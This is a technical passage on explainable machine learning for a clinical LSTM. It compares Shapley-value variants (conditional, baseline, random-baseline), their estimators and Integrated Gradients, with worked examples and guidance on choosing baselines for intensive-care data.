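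Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that symmetry was redundant because consistency implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a mathematics thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample with two inputs. The output is 0 with neither input, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. A method that always adds the inputs in the same order gives the first 1 and the second 2, although they are interchangeable and their Shapley values are both 1.5. This method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so symmetry is needed to rule it out. A fixed order could make sense for hospital data, because the hours of a stay have a natural order.

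Van Batenburg proves that four conditions determine the Shapley value: local accuracy, missingness, and restricted versions of symmetry and consistency. The restricted versions compare only coalitions of inputs that are present in the case being explained. Without this restriction, the conditions can contradict each other. For example, if two inputs are interchangeable in the model but only one is present, missingness gives the absent input 0 and unrestricted symmetry then gives the present input 0, so neither can account for the output. The restriction makes no difference when every cell of the grid is present, as is usual for a clinical model.

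### Three value functions

The uniqueness theorem applies only after the analyst has chosen the value function v. An LSTM needs a value in every cell of its input grid, so the analyst must decide what replaces the unknown cells. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares three choices. In each, x_S denotes the patient's values for the known inputs.

- Conditional expectation: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. This is the average output over patients who have the same known values as this patient.
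- One fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′ elsewhere). Unknown inputs take their values from a single baseline x′. This gives Baseline Shapley.
- Random baselines: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′ elsewhere)]. Unknown inputs take their values from a randomly drawn patient X′, whether or not that patient resembles the one being explained.

Each value function gives a valid set of Shapley values, and the three sets can differ for the same patient and model. Suppose a model takes mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) and systolic pressure as inputs but uses only the mean. Its log-odds rise by 0.05 for every 1 mmHg fall in mean pressure. The average patient has a mean pressure of 80 mmHg, the patient being explained has 60 mmHg, and systolic pressure in the data is always 40 mmHg higher than the mean. The table gives v relative to the average patient.

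| Known inputs | Conditional expectation | Fixed baseline (mean 80, systolic 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Systolic pressure only | +1.0 | 0 |
| Mean pressure only | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Both | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the conditional expectation, a systolic pressure of 100 implies a mean pressure of 60. Whichever pressure is added first gets the full 1.0, so each gets 0.5 on average. With the fixed baseline, mean pressure gets 1.0 and systolic pressure gets 0. Random baselines give the same result as the fixed one.

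Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a similar case in *The Explanation Game*. A hiring model for a removals company scores applicants only on whether they are male, but every good lifter in the data is a man. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP gives 0.05 to each feature, while random baselines give 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. The conditional attributions would mislead anyone checking the model for discrimination.

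Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real medical data. They trained a lasso regression, a linear model that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model kept three of its ten variables: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Baseline Shapley gave the other seven zero attribution, but conditional SHAP gave them non-zero attributions. These satisfy Dummy for the conditional value function, because knowing an unused variable changes the expected output, but violate it for the model itself, which is what the analyst usually wants to understand.

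Conditional expectations are also hard to estimate. One method averages the model's output over training patients who match the known values, but continuous measurements rarely match exactly. If each of a patient's values is unique, that patient is the only match. The first input to join then gets all the credit in every ordering, so all inputs get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would have this effect. Accepting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be. The problem is much worse in a grid of 3,648 cells, where a few known vital signs can exclude every other patient.

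Random baselines are easier to analyse because, as Merrick and Taly prove, their Shapley values are the average of the Baseline Shapley values for the individual baselines. Completeness, dummy and linearity still hold, though completeness is now measured from the model's average output over the baselines. Symmetry can fail, as in Merrick and Taly's other hiring model, which requires an applicant to be both male and a good lifter and so treats the two features alike. For a man who lifts well, random baselines give 0.45 to lifting but only 0.05 to sex, because 90% of the applicants in the data are men and a value that most baselines share gets little credit.

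Only Shapley values computed with a fixed baseline have a uniqueness theorem stated in terms of the model itself. Sundararajan and Najmi derive it from completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, plus minor technical conditions. Under demand monotonicity, if raising an input never lowers the output, raising the patient's value for that input must not lower its attribution. The theorem doesn't specify which baseline to use, so the analyst has to choose one.

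### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither approach is right in general. They call conditional values "observational" and random-baseline values "interventional". The intervention changes the model's inputs, not the patient's treatment.

Their example of when to be true to the model is an applicant who is refused a bank loan and wants to know what would change the decision. Attributing the refusal to a feature that the model ignores wouldn't help the applicant. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and reset up to ten features per applicant to their average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the features were ranked by interventional Shapley values. This result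 follows almost directly from algebra. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ is its average, and this is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature returns to its average.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about the particular model, since several models may fit equally well and a sparse one may pick one gene from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a lasso model, conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than interventional ones did. They also point out that an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated variables together, spreads credit among correlated genes within the model. Fitting an elastic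 net and explaining it with interventional values therefore provides some of the advantage of conditional values.

Conditional values can reveal that a model depends on a proxy. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit even though it was not an input to the model, and the other features' shares fell. This could help detect a model that reconstructs a deliberately omitted sensitive attribute. But one can't tell from this value whether a model uses the attribute itself or something correlated with it. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can find proxies.

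The main objection to fixed and random baselines is that they create impossible patients. In the blood-pressure example, the fixed baseline tests a mean pressure of 60 with a systolic pressure of 120, a combination that never occurs in the data. This was harmless because the model ignored systolic pressure, but a network that uses both may respond unpredictably. Clinical grids allow stranger combinations. For example, a coalition may include the lactate measured at hour 1 but not its forward-filled copy at hour 2. The two values then differ, even though the flag still indicates that no new measurement was taken at hour 2.

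The two approaches agree when the inputs are statistically independent, but heart rates in neighbouring hours are far from independent. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each as ongoing. Fixed or random baselines are better for auditing what a network computes, because attributing anything to a cell the network doesn't use is wrong for that purpose. However, the audit then depends partly on how the network behaves on out-of-distribution inputs.

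The name "SHAP" doesn't identify which version a study used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional expectations, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation practical. Under that assumption, SHAP becomes the random-baseline version. If the model is also linear, a single baseline of average values is enough. Much of the software applies these simplifications to nonlinear networks with dependent inputs.

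### Estimating the values

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v for every coalition. For 3,648 cells there are 2³⁶⁴⁸ coalitions, or about 10¹⁰⁹⁸, so software has to approximate. The table compares four general estimators. TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP and DeltaSHAP are adaptations for time series that reduce the number of players.

| Estimator | What it approximates | Do attributions add up after few samples? | Does an ignored cell always get 0? |
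|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Shapley values for fixed or random baselines | Yes | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Usually the same | Yes | No |
| DeepSHAP | The same, through layer-wise rules that may not reach it | Only if the rule for every operation ensures it | No |
| GradientSHAP | IG averaged over baselines | Only approximately | Yes |

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. It draws a random ordering of the cells, starts from a baseline, and switches the cells to the patient's values one at a time, running the model after each switch. The change in output after a cell is switched is one sample of that cell's contribution. It repeats this with new orderings, and with new baselines if there are several, then averages each cell's samples. One ordering of 3,648 cells takes 3,649 model evaluations, so 100 orderings take about 365,000.

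The contributions within an ordering always add up to the output for the patient minus the output for the baseline. Completeness therefore holds after a single ordering, even though the individual attributions may still be very inaccurate. With IG, a completeness gap indicates numerical error, but here the gap is always zero, so the error has to be measured another way. Merrick and Taly draw a new baseline and a new set of orderings for each estimate, then compute a 95% confidence interval as the mean of the N estimates ± 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by √N.

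In their bicycle-rental model, the hour of day had an attribution of −10 rentals when they used 100 baselines, and the interval ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. Even this more precise average was misleading because positive and negative values cancelled. The hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Analysts should look at the spread across baselines as well as the mean.

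### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a weighted linear regression:

1. Choose a coalition and code each cell as 1 if it is known and 0 if it is not.
2. Fill the unknown cells from the baselines, run the model on each completed grid, and average the outputs to get v.
3. Give the coalition the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where s is its size and C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size.
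4. After repeating this for many coalitions, fit v ≈ φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ by weighted least squares, where zᵢ is the 0 or 1 for cell i. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions.

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must fit those two exactly. In the blood-pressure and heart-rate example, the two attributions must therefore add up to 1.2. The single-input coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimises (0.4 − φ₁)² + (0.3 − φ₂)² under that constraint. The solution is φ₁ = 0.65 and φ₂ = 0.55, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression over all coalitions always gives the Shapley values, and van Batenburg supplies steps missing from their proof.

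With only a sample of coalitions, KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley values. Completeness still holds because the regression enforces it, but a cell the model ignores can get a small non-zero attribution by chance. The number of samples needed grows with the number of cells. A regression with 3,648 unknowns has no unique solution until there are at least about that many different coalitions, and with fewer, any regularisation in the software affects the answer. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. They found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than permutation sampling on decision trees with 10 and 100 inputs, using a version of permutation sampling that estimated each input separately.

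### DeepSHAP and LSTM gates

DeepSHAP avoids thousands of model evaluations by working backwards through the network. It builds on DeepLIFT, which runs the network once on the patient's data and once on the baseline and records every unit's activation. For each nonlinear unit, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. This multiplier replaces the gradient in the chain rule, and DeepLIFT then multiplies each cell's combined multiplier by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. In the saturated example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input by −2 and its output by −1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and x correctly gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1.

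The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its only baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows that this targets the wrong quantity for nonlinear models, and instead averages the attributions over many baselines. The paper proves that the attributions satisfy completeness if the rule used at every layer does, and that they are exact if every layer is linear.

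Like DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi consider f = x₁x₂x₃, with every input going from 0 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives each input 1/3. The layer-wise calculation gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃). A network that subtracts the second version from the first always outputs 0, yet x₁ would get −1/4 and x₃ +1/4. An LSTM's memory also nests products, and the oldest measurements pass through the most gates, so their share of the credit can depend on the nesting. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that axiomatic methods or interpretable models may be more suitable for high-stakes decisions.

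Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule usually approximated IG well. On recurrent networks with multiplicative gates, such as LSTMs, however, it diverged from IG, failed to produce meaningful results and lost completeness. They illustrate the problem with h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. The multipliers for the two ReLUs are 0.5 and 1, and their formulation uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, which is 1 for each factor. The attributions are therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1, which sum to 2 instead of 1. IG gives 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.

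A rule that divides each product among its factors, using their Shapley values for that product, would restore completeness, but the result would still depend on how the network nests its products. Implementations may or may not include such a rule. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), by DeepLIFT's developers, said the method should handle gated memory units, but their later paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), listed its application to recurrent networks as an open question.

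The SHAP library does not prevent users from applying DeepSHAP to an LSTM. SHAP's *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification* applies DeepExplainer, the library's implementation of DeepSHAP, to an LSTM that classifies film reviews. The library's documentation describes the output as approximate and lists an additivity check that is on by default. A GitHub comment mentions many complaints that DeepExplainer's outputs do not add up as expected, but does not specify how many involve LSTMs. Anyone who uses DeepSHAP on an LSTM should leave the check on and treat a failure as a reason to change estimators. Even if the check passes, they should compare the attributions for a few patients with those from permutation sampling.

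### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP draws a random baseline x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′), and multiplies each cell's gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. It repeats this many times and averages:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))], averaged over x′ and α.

For any one baseline, the average over α is the IG formula, so GradientSHAP estimates IG averaged over baselines, also called expected gradients. It does not switch cells on one at a time, and more samples do not bring it closer to the Shapley values of SHAP's coalition game. For the earlier function f = u·p², with the same baseline, GradientSHAP converges to the IG values of 1/3 for u and 2/3 for p, while permutation sampling and KernelSHAP converge to 1/2 for each.

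GradientSHAP estimates the expected Aumann–Shapley value, a continuous relative of the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey call it an estimator of the expected Shapley value, which is accurate only if "Shapley value" means the Aumann–Shapley value, and they note that the Aumann–Shapley formula is identical to IG's. A study that reports agreement between IG and GradientSHAP has therefore compared two versions of nearly the same method, and any difference in their results comes from the baselines or sampling error.

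Like IG, GradientSHAP is implementation invariant, and one backward pass gives a sample for every cell in the grid. Completeness holds only on average. For u·p², a single sample at α = 0.5 gives 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 0.75 instead of 1. As with IG, the analyst can therefore detect sampling error from the gap between the sum of the attributions and their expected total, which for GradientSHAP is the patient's output minus the average output over the baselines.

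## When Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree and when they differ

To isolate disagreement caused by the methods themselves, suppose an analyst applies IG and Baseline Shapley to the same model and patient, with the same baseline and output scale. The analyst runs IG until it converges, computes Baseline Shapley exactly, and treats each cell as a separate player, because grouping hours together can itself cause disagreement. Both sets of attributions then add up to the same total, but they may still divide it differently among the cells.

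### Two routes through the same box

For a model with two inputs, heart rate and blood pressure, the baseline and the patient are opposite corners of a rectangle. Each of the other two corners combines one patient value with one baseline value. IG follows the diagonal, changing both inputs together. Baseline Shapley follows the edges, changing heart rate first on one route and blood pressure first on the other, and averages the results.

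With d inputs, the rectangle becomes a box with 2ᵈ corners and d! routes along its edges. Baseline Shapley depends only on the model's outputs at the corners (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022, *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*), whereas IG depends only on the model's gradients along the diagonal.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe how Shapley values can approach IG values for a smooth model. They divide each input's change into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. The routes then zigzag through the box and concentrate around the diagonal as m grows. In the earlier example u·p², where u is urea and p is the fall in blood pressure, u's Shapley attribution is 1/3 + 1/(6m). This gives 0.5 with one step, 0.417 with two and 0.35 with ten, compared with an IG value of 1/3.

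How far apart the two routes are depends on the interaction between the inputs. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how fast one input's effect changes as the other input moves. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, use Stokes' theorem, which turns an integral around the edge of a region into an integral over its area. The difference between IG and an edge route is the mixed derivative added up over the triangle between them. With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, combining their equations for the two triangles gives

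Shapley₂ − IG₂ = ½ × (interaction below the diagonal − interaction above it).

The mixed derivative of u·p² is 2p. With p on the vertical axis, it integrates to 2/3 above the diagonal and 1/3 below, so Baseline Shapley attributes 1/6 less to p than IG does.

### Models for which the answers are identical

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree for two kinds of model. The first is an additive model, f = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, with differentiable components. No input's effect depends on any other input, so every path from the baseline x′ to the input x gives input i the same attribution, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Logistic regression is an example when its output is expressed in log-odds.

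The second is a product in which each variable appears once, such as x₁x₂x₃. Switching each input from its baseline to the patient's value at a random time between 0 and 1 produces the random order that the Shapley value requires. At time α, each of the other inputs has switched with probability α. On IG's path, each has moved a fraction α of the way to the patient's value. When the output is linear in each input separately, as it is here, the two methods give the same average effect.

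Feng, Zhou and colleagues confirm this algebraically by expanding the product along the diagonal. The term in which k other inputs have the patient's values carries a factor αᵏ(1 − α)ᵈ⁻¹⁻ᵏ. Integrating this factor over α from 0 to 1 gives k!(d − 1 − k)!/d!, the weight in the Shapley subset formula. The game theorist Guillermo Owen extended this to every coalition game. As *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, any such game has a multilinear extension (a sum of products in which no variable appears twice), and integrating its gradient along the diagonal gives the Shapley values.

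Because both methods are linear, they also agree for any sum of additive and multilinear parts. Conversely, Sun and Sundararajan prove that a smooth model must have this form if the methods agree for every baseline and every patient.

For a single baseline and patient, the condition for agreement is weaker, since the interaction only has to balance across one diagonal. Hama and colleagues prove that when each input is rescaled to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the patient, the methods agree on any product h(z₁)h(z₂)… that applies the same function h to each input, such as exp(z₁)exp(z₂). These products are the same on both sides of the diagonal. Hama and colleagues call such functions "quite special", and few clinical interactions will be that symmetrical.

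Exact agreement is useful for checking code. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares IG and SHAP on a linear model and treats their perfect agreement as a test of the software, not as a finding about the methods. An analyst can run the same test on a clinical grid by fitting a logistic regression and explaining its log-odds with both methods. If they disagree, the cause is a bug, a mismatched baseline or inaccurate estimation.

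### Three small models

The table compares the methods on three functions that fall outside the additive and multilinear class.

| Model | Change from baseline to patient | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of a sum | Log-odds start at −3; a adds 2, b adds 1 | a: 0.3012, b: 0.1514 | a: 0.3017, b: 0.1509 |
| u·p² | u and p both go from 0 to 1 | u: 1/2, p: 1/2 | u: 1/3, p: 2/3 |
| max(a, b) | a goes from 0 to 1, b from 0 to 0.8 | a: 0.6, b: 0.4 | a: 1, b: 0 |

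In the first model, the predicted probability rises from 4.7% to 50%, and the methods differ by less than 0.001. They would agree exactly if the curve were a parabola, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab is additive plus multilinear. The close agreement here is partly luck, because the sigmoid's departures from a parabola largely cancel over this range. With the contributions doubled to 4 and 2, Baseline Shapley attributes 0.684 and 0.222 of the change in probability to the two inputs, while IG attributes 0.603 and 0.302. In log-odds, both methods give exactly 4 and 2. Log-odds are therefore the better scale for comparing the two methods, because the final sigmoid can't add a disagreement of its own.

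For u·p², the size of the disagreement depends on the baseline, and it matters most when the interaction is zero there. Feng, Zhou and colleagues give formulas for this kind of interaction with any baseline. Subtracting the IG formula from the Baseline Shapley formula shows that the attributions to u differ by Δu × (Δp)²/6, where Δ is the distance from the baseline. If u and p both go from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the difference is still 1/6, but the output rises by 7 instead of 1. Baseline Shapley then attributes 2.5 to u and 4.5 to p, while IG attributes 2.33 to u and 4.67 to p.

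The maximum function represents a model that responds to the worse of two signals, such as respiratory failure (a) and circulatory failure (b). Along the straight path from the baseline to the input, a is always larger, so only a has a nonzero gradient and IG gives it all the credit. Baseline Shapley also includes the order in which b is added first and raises the output by 0.8, so b gets some of the credit.

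Unlike Baseline Shapley, IG can distinguish max(a, b) from a + b − ab for this patient and baseline. The two functions have the same outputs at all four corners of the rectangle, so Baseline Shapley gives 0.6 and 0.4 for both. IG gives 1 and 0 for the maximum, but 0.6 and 0.4 for a + b − ab, because that function is multilinear.

IG's attributions for the maximum are also less stable. If b rises from 0.8 to 1.01, IG's attributions to the two inputs switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.01, while Baseline Shapley's move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.51. A standard LSTM has no maximum operation, so its attributions would change more gradually, but a model that takes the maximum of its hidden states over time could show the same jump.

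### How LSTM gates can cause a disagreement

An LSTM unit can produce a close approximation of u·p². Suppose its memory starts empty, urea supplies the new content, and a fall in blood pressure opens both the input gate and the output gate. The memory, c, is then the input gate times the content, and the hidden state is the output gate times tanh(c). If we replace each curve with a straight line, both gates become p, the content becomes u, and tanh(c) becomes c, so the hidden state is p × (p × u) = u·p².

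Real gates are sigmoids and never close completely, so we also check the unit without the straight-line simplification. Let both gates be the sigmoid of 4p − 2, which runs from 0.12 to 0.88 as p goes from 0 to 1, and let the content be tanh(u), which runs from 0 to 0.76. The hidden state rises from 0 to 0.516. Baseline Shapley gives 0.263 to urea and 0.252 to blood pressure, almost an equal split. IG gives 0.159 (31%) to urea and 0.357 (69%) to blood pressure. These shares are fairly close to those from the straight-line version.

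The two methods disagree because one reading enters the product twice. If blood pressure opened only the input gate and heart rate opened the output gate, the simplified unit would be a product of three different variables, and both methods would give each variable a third of the credit. A reading can easily enter the product more than once in an LSTM, since all three gates and the new content take the same row of the grid as input. The hidden state also carries a reading's influence into the gates of later hours, where the reading can multiply its own earlier effect.

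*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes the general pattern by dividing a model's output into pure interactions, each of which is zero when any of its inputs is at its baseline value. Baseline Shapley divides each interaction equally among its inputs, whatever the formula, while IG follows the exponent rule given earlier. If blood pressure enters a product k times and urea once, IG gives blood pressure k/(k + 1) of the credit, and Baseline Shapley gives it half.

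*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same exponent rule for expected gradients, the quantity that GradientSHAP estimates.

When the methods disagree about a variable that might control several gates, an analyst can check whether the LSTM uses it in this way. We can't infer from this how often trained clinical LSTMs do so.

### The axioms that separate the methods

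IG and Baseline Shapley share most of their axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish them by demand monotonicity, which only Baseline Shapley satisfies, and proportionality, which only IG satisfies.

Under demand monotonicity, if raising an input never lowers the output, it must not lower that input's attribution either. To see IG violate this, consider min(a, b), a model that responds to the milder of two signals, with a baseline of 0 and b equal to 1. When a is 0.9, IG gives it the whole 0.9. When a rises to 1.1, the output rises to 1 but IG's attribution to a falls to 0, because b is now the smaller input. Baseline Shapley's attribution to a rises from 0.45 to 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function with inputs of 5 and 1, but print Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. By their own definition, the values are 0.5 each.)

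Baseline Shapley can violate the proportionality axiom, which applies to models that depend only on the sum of their inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with a zero baseline and inputs of 5 and 1, IG divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

Neither axiom applies directly to the disagreement over u·p². That function doesn't depend on a sum, and both methods' attributions rise when the inputs do. But proportionality determines the answer indirectly, because

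u·p² = [(u + 2p)³ − 2(u + p)³ + u³ − 6p³] / 6.

When u and p are both 1, the first cube is 27, and by proportionality u gets 9 and p gets 18. The second cube is 8, and each gets 4. The other two terms belong entirely to u and p respectively. By linearity, u gets (9 − 8 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and p gets (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3.

Baseline Shapley's attributions also stay the same when an input is recoded in any way that preserves the order of its values, a result by Sprumont and Wang that Sun and Sundararajan cite. Suppose the hospital gives the model q = p² instead of p, and rewrites the model as u·q so that every prediction stays the same. Baseline Shapley still gives 1/2 to each input. IG's attribution to the fall in blood pressure changes from 2/3 to 1/2, because IG follows a straight path between the baseline and the input, and a path that is straight in q is curved in p. For the same reason, taking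 the logarithm of creatinine can change IG's attributions, although standardising it does not. A study that uses IG should therefore report any nonlinear transformation of its inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorems borrow from the cost-sharing literature and have the same gap as the original uniqueness claim for IG. Lundstrom and colleagues again close this gap for IG by adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity. The examples above follow directly from the two formulas, so they don't depend on these theorems.

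### Why neither answer is a mistake

The output of u·p² falls to zero if either urea (u) or blood pressure (p) returns to its baseline value. Both inputs are equally necessary, which is a good reason to give them equal credit. But if both worsen gradually together, changes in blood pressure account for two thirds of the rise in output, so there is also a good case for giving blood pressure two thirds of the credit.

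Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour IG's reasoning. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs 2 above the baseline, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit. Baseline Shapley splits the credit equally, which they call "intuitively incorrect". The equal split looks odd if credit should reflect how the function works, but less odd if it should reflect what happens when an input is absent. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends IG for applications where a larger contribution deserves a larger share, and Shapley values for those where related inputs, such as adjacent pixels, should receive similar attributions.

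For the maximum, IG attributes the output to the signal that determined it, while Baseline Shapley also gives some credit to the signal that would have raised the output almost as far on its own. A clinician may instead want to know how much the predicted risk would fall if the worse signal returned to its baseline value. Neither method gives this decrease, which is 0.2.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That applies here because the baseline, the output and the calculation's accuracy are controlled. But a disagreement between two software packages run on their default settings may well result from a mistake.

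### How large the differences were in simulations

Feng, Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the methods differ on fitted neural networks. They simulated 10,000 observations with independent inputs, each distributed uniformly between −1 and 2, and trained feed-forward ReLU networks on them. They compared the attributions at 100 random points, using the midpoint, 0.5, as the baseline for every input.

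The first function was a sum of five separate curves, so the two methods agree exactly on it. They differed slightly on the network because it introduced interactions while fitting the data. The second function had eight inputs and included the terms x₁x₂, 0.5x₃x₄², 2max(x₅, x₆) and 1.5|x₇ + x₈|. The methods already disagree on most of these terms, and fitting a network did not make the differences much larger. The paper concludes that the differences are "not excessively big" and recommends Baseline Shapley, mainly because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

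The results appear only as histograms, without a summary of how large the differences are relative to the attributions. The design also limited some of these differences, because no input could be more than 1.5 from its baseline value. By the formula above, the methods could differ by at most 0.28 on 0.5x₃x₄². On 2max(x₅, x₆), they can differ by almost 1.5 when both inputs are near the top of their range.

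The experiment is reassuring about feed-forward networks with a few independent inputs. An LSTM with 3,648 correlated input cells has gates, a hidden state and far more opportunities for one reading to multiply another, so the size of the disagreement has to be measured on the clinical model.

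## Choosing the baseline and handling missing measurements

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution, even when IG and SHAP agree exactly. Suppose a model's log-odds of death fall by 0.05 for every extra 1 mmHg of systolic pressure. A patient's pressure is 100 now and was 90 three hours ago. With a typical value of 120 as the baseline, the attribution to blood pressure is −0.05 × (100 − 120) = +1.0. With the patient's earlier 90 as the baseline, it is −0.05 × (100 − 90) = −0.5. IG and SHAP give the same number for each baseline because the model is linear. Both attributions are correct, because the patient's pressure is below the typical value but has risen over the past three hours.

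Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, found a similar dependence on the baseline in a neural network that estimates global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. They attributed its estimate of 15.4°C for 2022 to regions of the map. With an all-zero map as the baseline, most of the attribution went to the broad band between 55° south and 55° north, whereas with the average map for 1850–1880 it went mostly to midlatitude regions such as the Himalayas and North America. IG and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results for each baseline, probably because the network was small and the task close to linear. Anyone who compares two methods with different baselines can therefore mistake an effect of the baselines for a difference between the methods.

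### Five baselines and their questions

Merrick and Taly recommend formulating a question of the form "why this prediction rather than that one?" before computing anything. The table applies five common baselines, with invented baseline pressures, to the patient with a pressure of 100.

| Baseline | Clinical question | Baseline pressure | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros in standardised data | How does this patient differ from the average patient? | 118 | +0.9 |
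| Textbook normal values | Why is the risk higher than a healthy person's? | 120 | +1.0 |
| Random training patients | Why does the prediction differ from the average prediction? | 118 on average | +0.9 |
| Matched patients, here others with sepsis | Why does the risk differ from that of similar patients? | 96 on average | −0.2 |
| The patient's own earlier window | What has changed? | 90 | −0.5 |

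All zeros is the easiest baseline to reproduce, and it avoids defining a patient whose data contain no information. That idea makes little sense according to *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), which used the training average as the baseline for its prostate cancer patients. But the average intensive-care patient is ill. If the baseline lactate is a mean of 2.5 mmol/L, a patient's lactate of 2.5 gets zero attribution, although most laboratories would report that value as raised.

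Zero also has a different meaning in unstandardised columns. In the benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which includes missingness flags and category columns, an all-zero grid represents a patient with no measurements for 48 hours who fits none of the level-of-consciousness categories. It is safer to write the baseline in clinical units and pass it through the model's own preprocessing.

A baseline of textbook normal values is familiar to clinicians, but intensive-care data contain few healthy people, so the network may respond unpredictably to it. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose using a synthetic version of the same patient's data with the disease removed. In three medical imaging datasets, IG gave more faithful and clinically relevant attributions with these baselines than with zeros, noise,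 blurred images or random training samples.

The error, measured against a perfect disease-free version of the input, is provably at most a constant times the baseline's distance from that version. This bound limits only the worst case, so a more distant baseline can still do well. Using this approach on an intensive-care grid would first require building a generator of realistic healthy physiology over 48 hours.

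Using a sample of training patients as the baseline avoids relying on any one reference patient. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that samples are common because a neutral baseline may not exist. Each prediction is then compared with the model's average output over the sample, which may not match the output for any patient, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. If a model gives seven patients in eight a risk of 2% and the eighth a risk of 90%, the average is 13%.

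Small samples also make the attributions unstable. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of radiotherapy risk in breast cancer, redrew samples of 30 cases and found a mean rank correlation of only 0.59 between the SHAP attributions. The top-ten lists shared about six attributes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a bedside monitoring system, measured top-five agreement of 0.776 with 25 training windows and 0.869 with 100, while using 200 added only another 0.013. Only 4.4% of its windows contained an event, so a random 100 included four or five, and the system compares each patient mostly with uneventful monitoring.

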